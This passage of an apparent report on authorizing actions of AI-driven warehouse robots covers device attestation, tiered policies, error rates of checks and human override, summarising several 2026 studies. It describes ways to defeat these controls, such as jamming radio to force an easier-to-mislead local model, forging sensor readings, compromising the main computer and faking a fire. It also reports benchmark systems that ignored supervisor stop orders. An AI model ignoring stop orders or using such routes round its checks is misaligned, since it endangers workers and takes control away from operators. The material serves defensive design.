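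To close the gap between devices, the verifier names a time at which all of them attest. This requires synchronised clocks, which cost less than $0.60 per device. Devices without one estimate the moment from their place in the network. If a request needs t milliseconds for each step, including the time to check it, and the farthest device is H steps away, a device h steps away waits

(H − h)t

before it attests. With three devices in a line and 14 milliseconds per step, the nearest waits 28 milliseconds, the next waits 14 and the last doesn't wait at all. All three start 42 milliseconds after the verifier sends the request.

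Frolikov and colleagues calculate that in a line of 10,000 devices, with one millisecond per step, this reduces the spread in starting times from 10 seconds to 1 millisecond, the drift of a typical timer. The estimate depends on knowing the delays. If every step took 1.5 milliseconds instead of the assumed 1, the last device would start about 5 seconds after the first. They recommend using the network's average delay, which corrects a consistent error like this one but not delays that vary from moment to moment.

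The prototype consisted of three devices on reprogrammable chips, each connected directly to a laptop. Larger networks, of up to a million devices, existed only in simulation, and the simulations covered the version with clocks. Attestation took 343 milliseconds for any number of devices connected directly to the verifier, but when the devices formed a line, the time grew in proportion to their number.

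TRAIN suits simple parts such as a motor controller, but the main computer is too complex for it. The manufacturer also has to build in extra hardware. Frolikov and colleagues exclude physical attacks and jamming from their threat model. An attacker may also exploit a bug to run approved instructions in the wrong order, and the device would still pass the check because its program memory hasn't changed.

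### Updates, revocation and repairs

Every update makes some reference values obsolete. If the robots receive new software before the verifier has the new values, they all fail attestation and stop. If the verifier keeps accepting the old values, an attacker can reinstall an old version with a known flaw. The operator should add the new values, update the robots, confirm that each one reports the new version, and then delete the old values.

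During the changeover, each of a robot's eight components can be in its old or new version, which makes 256 possible combinations. A verifier that checks each component separately accepts all of them, although the supplier may have tested only the all-old and all-new robots. A new scanner might send distances in millimetres to an old motor controller that expects centimetres. The operator can prevent this by approving whole sets of versions.

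Updates can also change keys. SPDM allows a component to derive its working key from its firmware, much as DICE does. The hardware identity key that certifies the working key stays the same, so the operator should put the hardware key on its list to keep an updated device from looking like a new one. Similarly, an authorised update changes the time recorded in TRAIN, so the verifier must learn the new time.

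A flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors affects a whole chip family, so responding to it is more disruptive than revoking one component's stolen key. If 30 of 50 robots contain the same vulnerable TPM, rejecting it leaves the warehouse with 20 robots, and the operator may be tempted to wait. Requiring newer firmware is enough if the flaw never exposed the chips' keys. Otherwise the operator has to replace the hardware or stop relying on its evidence. Buying from two manufacturers limits how many robots one flaw affects, but requires maintaining two sets of reference values. The revocation also has to reach every component that checks keys, including the motor controllers.

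A replacement scanner comes with a new key, a new calibration certificate and probably a slightly different position. The technician has to record all three and remove the old scanner's key from the list of accepted keys. Otherwise someone could take the discarded scanner, leave it facing an empty room, and relay its signed readings to the robot. The motor controller should accept a new scanner only with the operator's signature, because otherwise an attacker could install their own. The operator still has to trust the technician, so a second person could approve the change.

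### Working without a network

Metal shelving blocks radio signals, so the robot will sometimes lose contact with the policy server. If its permissions last 0.3 seconds, it will stop almost at once, perhaps with a pallet in the air. A longer permission, such as ten minutes, would let it continue, but revocation might then take ten minutes to have any effect. In their post *Disconnected but resilient*, Google Cloud employees Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) recommend that a disconnected agent keep working in a reduced mode. They also want to revoke a misbehaving agent's credentials instantly, but the operator can't do that to a robot it can't reach.

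The operator can reduce this risk by making the offline permission narrower than the normal one. The offline permission might allow the robot only to finish lowering its pallet and return to the charger at 0.3 metres per second. The robot could travel 180 metres in ten minutes at that speed, compared with 720 at its usual speed. The scanner and the motor controller are both on the robot, so the check for people in the way continues without a network.

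Meyer and Larmanjat suggest that an agent which normally uses a large model in the cloud switch to a smaller one on the device when the connection fails. For attestation, the smaller model is a different agent, even though it takes over the same task. The operator has to test it separately, add its hash to the reference values before the connection fails, and decide whether the mandate covers it. An attacker might prefer the smaller model, perhaps because it is easier to mislead, and could jam the radio to force the switch.

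The robot also needs a reliable way to tell when the offline permission has expired. If it relies on a clock that software can set, an altered program can extend the permission forever. A timer in the motor controller is safer, but it may reset when the power goes off. The controller should therefore cancel every permission when it restarts, even if this leaves the robot stopped in the aisle until it reconnects or someone fetches it.

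## How hardware and sensor evidence should enter the decision

When the robot requests entry to the aisle, the operator may have a signature from its key, a quote covering its software, a battery level, a position and a distance. The policy has to combine these into one decision, even though any of them can be wrong, late or missing. How it does so determines which errors stop a harmless trip and which allow a dangerous one.

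### Conditions that hold in every possible state

In symbols, Or's authorization function is

ρ = G(a, s, C, e),

where ρ is the decision, a the proposed action, s the estimated state, C the constraints and e the evidence. Each constraint is a function cₖ(a, s) that is zero or negative when the constraint holds. For clearance, the function is the stopping distance minus the clearance. In Or's example, where the robot needs 0.95 metres and has 0.8, the function equals 0.15, so the constraint fails.

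The estimated state is uncertain, so Or also gives a cautious rule. Let U be the range of states that the evidence leaves possible. The policy authorizes the action only if

max cₖ(a, s) ≤ 0, taken over every s in U and every constraint k.

Every constraint must therefore hold even in the worst state in the range. Suppose the scanner reads 1.1 metres with an error of up to 0.1, and the brakes slow the robot at 1.25 to 1.6 metres per second squared, depending on the load. The robot passes if each error is tested separately. With the worst clearance, it needs 0.95 metres to stop and has 1.0, and with the weakest braking, it needs 1.08 and has 1.1. But if both are at their worst, it needs 1.08 metres and has only 1.0, so the policy refuses.

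If the policy modifies the action instead of refusing, it chooses the closest action that satisfies the constraints. In Or's example, that is a speed of about 1.04 metres per second. The policy can calculate this because speed is a number. If a model proposes to "go round the boxes", the policy can't calculate the closest safe version until other software turns the proposal into a path and a speed.

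The rule protects people only if the true state lies within the range. If a worker stands 0.8 metres away but a mirror makes the scanner read 3.0 metres, an error allowance of 0.1 metres gives a range of 2.9 to 3.1 metres, and the policy authorizes the move.

Or's paper is a literature review and doesn't test the rule. It concludes that no existing line of research supplies a complete authorization layer, and his company may benefit from that conclusion. But the rule doesn't depend on that conclusion, because the rule closely resembles established methods in safe control.

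### Impact tiers

A policy also needs to treat a harmless mistake differently from one that could injure someone. *When Agents Control Robots* (Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea, 2026) proposes the Zero Trust Policy Model, which assigns every action to one of five impact tiers.

| Tier | Possible consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Digital only | Permit and log |
| 1 | Fully reversible | Permit and log |
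| 2 | Reversible with effort, or minor risk | Permit if the agent's trust score is high enough, otherwise defer |
| 3 | Equipment damage or minor harm | Defer, and deny if nobody answers in time |
| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Deny unless two people have authorized it beforehand |

To defer is to suspend the action and ask a human. The tier of a request is

tier = max(tool tier, parameter tier, context tier).

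The operator sets the tool tier when registering the tool. The parameter tier depends on details such as speed, and the context tier on what sensors or perception agents report. Suppose the operator puts driving in tier 2 and the requested speed in tier 1. If the context tier is 0 because the aisle is empty, the request is in tier 2. If the scanner detects a person, the context tier rises to 4, because a loaded robot can cause serious injury, and the policy denies the same request.

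The trust score in tier 2 is a weak point. It depends partly on the agent's past behaviour, so an agent that has worked well for months may still have a high score after reading a malicious label.

The model also includes rules for sequences of actions, because several permitted actions can be dangerous together. In the warehouse, one pallet might leave enough room to pass, but three together could block the aisle. A policy that checks each request separately would permit all three.

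### What the robot-arm experiment measured

Ranathunga and colleagues argue that the limits must come from outside the AI model, and they ran an experiment to support this. Four cooperating agents controlled a small industrial arm. In every run they were asked to make the same sweeping movement, with no mention of speed. The prompt described either no hazard, a fragile glass object below the arm's path, or a person standing half a metre from the base. Two models each ran all three versions ten times, giving 60 traces.

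| Condition | Gemma 4, mean speed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 0.50 radians per second | 0.42 |
| Glass object | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Person nearby | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Gemma 4 didn't slow down for either hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 slowed for both, but it moved faster near the person, who belongs in the higher tier, than over the glass. With the person present, its speed ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 radians per second over ten identical requests. An attacker who can repeat a request could therefore keep sending it until one run is fast.

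The experiment shows that an operator can't rely on either model to choose a suitable speed, even when the prompt states the hazard outright. It covered only one movement, one arm and two models. It also didn't test how well sensors detect people, because the prompt described the hazards to the models in words.

Ranathunga and colleagues list 25 types of rule in their policy model and argue that these cover five classes of attack, including false sensor data and instructions passed from one agent to another. They have not yet tested the model or built the software that would enforce the rules. They plan to attack the software once it is built.

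### Whether a reading may grant authority

Under the maximum rule, context can raise a request's tier but never lower it below the tier of the tool and its parameters, so sensors seem able only to withdraw authority. An attacker can stop the robot by forging a report of a person, but can't turn a tier 4 tool into a tier 2 one by forging a report of an empty aisle.

However, a false "area empty" reading still removes a necessary restriction. If a worker is in the aisle but the scanner reports nobody, the context tier is 0 instead of 4, and the request falls from tier 4 to tier 2. The robot then drives toward the worker, even though the attacker hasn't lowered the tool's tier.

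The operator could prevent this by putting driving in tier 4 permanently. The scanner's readings, true or false, would then have no effect, and two people would have to authorize each of the robot's 200 trips in a shift. The scanner can save them this work only if its reading lifts a restriction when the aisle is clear. Calling this "not withdrawing authority" doesn't reduce the harm from a false reading.

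The wording of the rule determines what the robot does when the scanner fails. "Refuse if the scanner reports a person" lets the robot move when the scanner reports nothing, so an attacker can defeat the rule by cutting a wire. "Permit only if the scanner reports a clear aisle" stops the robot in the same situation. The operator should use the second form for any action that could hurt someone.

A clear sensor reading should be necessary for authorization but never sufficient. If a robot's mandate covers aisles 1 to 9, a perfect scan of aisle 12 doesn't authorize it to enter that aisle. The reading only satisfies a condition of a permission that a human has already given, so a forged reading can't extend that permission to other places or actions.

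Some systems let a sensor reading alone trigger an action, as when a smoke detector unlocks fire doors. This is reasonable if acting on a false alarm does much less harm than ignoring a real one. Unlocking an exit for a few minutes may meet that test, but unlocking a medicine store probably doesn't, since a thief could set off the detector.

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) combines conditions on the live state of the world with limits on the age of sensor data. It acknowledges that the policy cannot stop some attacks, and that stopping them requires sensor attestation, comparing different kinds of sensors, and searching the logs for anomalies.

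### The error rates of joint conditions

Suppose each of the operator's five checks wrongly refuses 1% of valid requests and the errors are independent. The policy then refuses

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of valid requests, or about ten in a shift of 200 trips. If the errors always occurred together, the figure would be 1%, and if they never did, it would be 5%. Or's version authorizes an action only when seven components are satisfied, including the existence of a fallback and an adequate record. At the same error rate, seven independent checks would refuse 6.8%.

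The extra checks don't make each danger correspondingly less likely. Suppose the scanner misses a worker in the robot's path 1% of the time. The other four checks cover the key, the software, the battery and the zone, so they all pass, and the robot drives at the worker. A second, independent sensor that looks for people would cut the miss rate to 0.01%, but raise wrongful refusals to about 5.9%. Duplicating the check on the worst danger helps the operator more than adding a check for a trivial one.

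Retrying a failed check reduces wrongful refusals but lets more dangerous requests through. If errors are independent between tries, a single retry cuts each check's wrongful refusals from 1% to 0.01%, and the five checks together wrongly refuse about 0.05%. But a dangerous request can pass on either try, so the probability that the scanner check misses the worker rises from 1% to 1.99%. It therefore makes more sense to retry the battery check than the clearance check.

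Most refusals will be mistakes if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The robot makes 6,000 requests in 30 shifts, so about six are dangerous. A policy that stops all six also refuses about 294 valid requests, so 98% of its refusals are wrong. Supervisors who see this will probably start overriding refusals by habit.

To measure both errors, Or recommends two rates. The unsafe-action intervention rate is the share of invalid actions that the policy interrupts, and the false block rate is the share of valid actions that it interrupts. A policy that refuses everything scores 100% on both. A third measure counts only interventions that come before the machine is committed to the action. If a policy interrupts 98 of 100 dangerous movements but eight of those interruptions come too late, its unsafe-action intervention rate is 98% and its score on the third measure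 is 90%.

### What two simulations found

Published tests give little guidance on how often a real policy would refuse valid requests. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a governance layer, software between an agent and a robot that checks each request and then monitors the action. They tested it only in simulation, on a robot arm with a mobile base. Over 1,000 trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions on average and refused none of the 493 authorized ones. The researchers attribute the absence of false refusals to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and expect some in real use.

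A proof shows that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks, yet 17 unauthorized requests passed them and went ahead. The proof rules out bypassing the checks, but the checks can still give the wrong result.

Violations that began after approval were harder to stop, and the layer detected 61.3% of them. This figure mostly reflects the detection probability that the researchers had fixed for each of the four simulated environments, which averaged 60%. When they raised the probability to its maximum in all four, detection reached 96.4%. They warn that a higher setting causes more false alarms, but give no false-alarm rates for this test.

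The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for people only in the environment labelled as shared with humans. Repeating the checks can't correct this. Five independent checks that each detect a violation 60% of the time would together catch 99%, but a monitor that doesn't check for people will miss them every time. If the warehouse operator labels the building "robots only" at night, the scanner check should stay on in case a cleaner comes in.

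*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the same lead authors, measures whether a robot's software stays within its rules as well as whether it finishes its task. The paper tested four planning systems on 125 scenarios in simulated household rooms. The one system with a governance layer scored 0.94 out of 1 for governance, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the others. It also completed fewer of its tasks, 69.6% against 88.0% to 89.6%.

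In 25 of the scenarios, a sensor degraded, delays grew or one of the robot's capabilities changed partway through. The governed system detected 88% of these changes, as did a system that writes its own control code and has no governance layer. The other two systems detected 84% and 56%. The explicit governance layer therefore gave no advantage over the best ungoverned system in detecting these changes, though the governed system responded more reliably after detecting them.

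The benchmark's developers wrote the tables that define correct behaviour, and two of the rival systems are simplified imitations of published designs. The developers say nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in deployment.

### Five checks through one computer

Each added check causes more wrongful refusals, but it may not add protection against an attacker. Suppose each of the operator's five checks ran on its own computer, and an attacker had an independent 1% chance of taking over each one. The chance of forging all five results would be one in ten billion. If all five results instead passed through the robot's main computer, the attacker would need to take over only that computer, and the chance would be 1%, the same as with a single check.

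For example, an attacker who breaks into the planning program after start-up leaves the key and the boot measurements unchanged, and can then falsely report a full battery, a position in aisle 7 and three metres of clear floor.

To count a policy's independent checks, the operator can list the components that could falsify each result and look for any that appear more than once. A protected link from the scanner to the motor controller, a separate battery controller and a fixed ceiling camera would each take one result out of the main computer's control. An attacker on the main computer could then still misuse the robot's key, but couldn't make a blocked aisle appear clear.

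*AuthGuard-R* (2026) splits the decision between two gates. One checks whether an action belongs to a mission the principal signed, and the other checks whether the action is safe. The design treats the planning model, text in the surroundings and unattested sensor descriptions as untrusted. Both gates still depend on a shared set of trusted components, including a clock and the software that estimates the robot's state. The formal guarantees no longer apply if an attacker compromises the authorization gate or its trusted state. The paper therefore recommends a small gate with fixed rules, which people can review and perhaps isolate in hardware. The robot's motor controller is a natural place for the safety gate, since every movement has to go through it.

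### When evidence is missing

A check can pass, fail or return nothing. Many programs replace a missing value with zero or "false". If "person present" becomes false whenever the scanner returns nothing, the robot drives even though someone may be in its way. Or's cautious rule avoids this because missing evidence widens the range of possible states. Without a reading, the clearance could be anything from zero upwards, so the constraint fails in the worst case and the policy denies permission. A reading past its age limit should also count as missing.

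Refusal is simple while the robot is standing still, but once it is moving, the right response depends on how quickly the lack of the missing fact could become dangerous.

| Missing input | Robot standing still | Robot moving |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Stay | Brake at once |
| Position | Stay | Stop before it could reach the edge of its zone |
| Battery level | Stay | Subtract the expected use from the last reading and go to the nearest safe place |
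| Evidence about software | Stay | Lower the pallet and stop when the current permission expires |

A person can step into the aisle within a second, but a battery rarely loses much charge in that time. Braking for every missing battery message would stop the robot needlessly and could endanger anyone following it.

The robot also has to stop safely. If the pallet would topple under braking harder than 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.40 metres to stop from its usual speed instead of 0.95. The policy should use the longer distance from the start, because by the time the scanner fails it is too late to slow down. Or's requirement for a fallback serves this purpose, since the policy must establish a safe way to stop before it authorizes the trip.

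Undoing the action is a less reliable fallback. In Qin and colleagues' simulated tests of the governance layer, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some actions couldn't be reversed, and other attempts failed at random. They note that on a physical machine, such a failure often means the arm can't return to a safe position. Similarly, a robot that has lifted a pallet may be unable to put it back because another pallet now occupies the space.

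### Emergencies in which refusal does harm

Suppose a fire starts while the robot is standing in front of an exit. Smoke prevents its scanner from measuring the clearance, so the policy doesn't allow it to move. The robot keeps blocking the exit even though every rule has worked as intended.

Qin and colleagues chose a fail-closed design, which halts all actions if their governance layer itself fails. A fail-open design would let actions continue without checks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that halting may cause failures in time-critical work and recommend backup components and a separate monitor for the layer.

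The best response depends on the harm from each mistake. Let p be the probability that someone is in the robot's path, H the harm if the robot hits them and K the harm if it stays where it is. Moving does less expected harm when

pH < K.

On an ordinary day, staying put causes only a delay. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as harmful (H = 1,000K), the robot should move only when the probability p of hitting someone is below 0.1%. If a blocked exit during a fire makes K 100 times larger, the limit rises to 10%. An attacker who fakes a fire can therefore get the robot to move at a higher risk of hitting someone.

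The operator should therefore decide in advance what the robot may do in response to an alarm. The robot might be allowed to sound a warning and move slowly two metres to one side, but not to continue its deliveries or enter another aisle. A mechanical release may be better, because it gives the agent no extra authority and works without any sensor. People could use it to disengage the brakes and push the robot away, if it is light enough. Better still, the operator can forbid the robot to stop in front of exits.

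Emergency stops should not depend on the policy server, because the server can stop or a message can get lost. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend leaving reflexes such as collision avoidance to the controller or to hardware, even though the server's checks are fast. In the simulation, the checks before an action almost always took less than a microsecond. The team expects messages on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds, during which the warehouse robot would travel at most 0.6 millimetres.

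### Human override

A human order to stop should work immediately, without a login or a check of the person's role. A false order wastes some time, and the operator can find out afterwards who gave it. An order to override a policy refusal is more dangerous, so it should require authentication, apply only to one specified request and expire quickly. If the scanner mistakes a hanging strip of plastic for a person, for example, the supervisor can authorize one slow pass through that spot, but shouldn't be able to switch off the scanner check for the rest of the shift.

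In the household benchmark, Qin and colleagues had a simulated supervisor interrupt 25 tasks to stop the robot or change its instructions. The governed system obeyed every time and completed 52% of the tasks. Two of the other systems never detected the orders and completed all the tasks. The system that writes its own code obeyed 40% of the time.

This affects how to interpret the governed system's lower overall success rate. It failed 25 more tasks than either of those two systems across the benchmark, 12 of them in the override scenarios. A robot that obeys an order to stop can't finish the job, so at least some of these failures are what the supervisor wanted. An operator who compared only completed deliveries would therefore prefer the systems that ignored people.

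The supervisor may also fail to answer. In some of the benchmark's scenarios, a review exceeds its time limit and the governed system then has to deny the action. Ranathunga and colleagues do the same for tier 3. Denying the action is safe if the robot is waiting at its charger, but if it is waiting in the aisle with a raised pallet, the policy should first have it lower the load.

Neither simulation tested human judgement. In the governance-layer study, random signals stood in for human approvals. The layer blocked every high-risk request that had no approval, which shows that it enforces the approval requirement but not that a person would approve the right requests.

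A person's approval adds independent evidence only if the person has a source of information other than the robot's sensors. A supervisor in an office who views the aisle through the robot's own camera will see the same false picture the policy receives. The two people who authorize a tier 4 action add little evidence if both rely on that camera, so at least one of them should stand where they can see the aisle directly.
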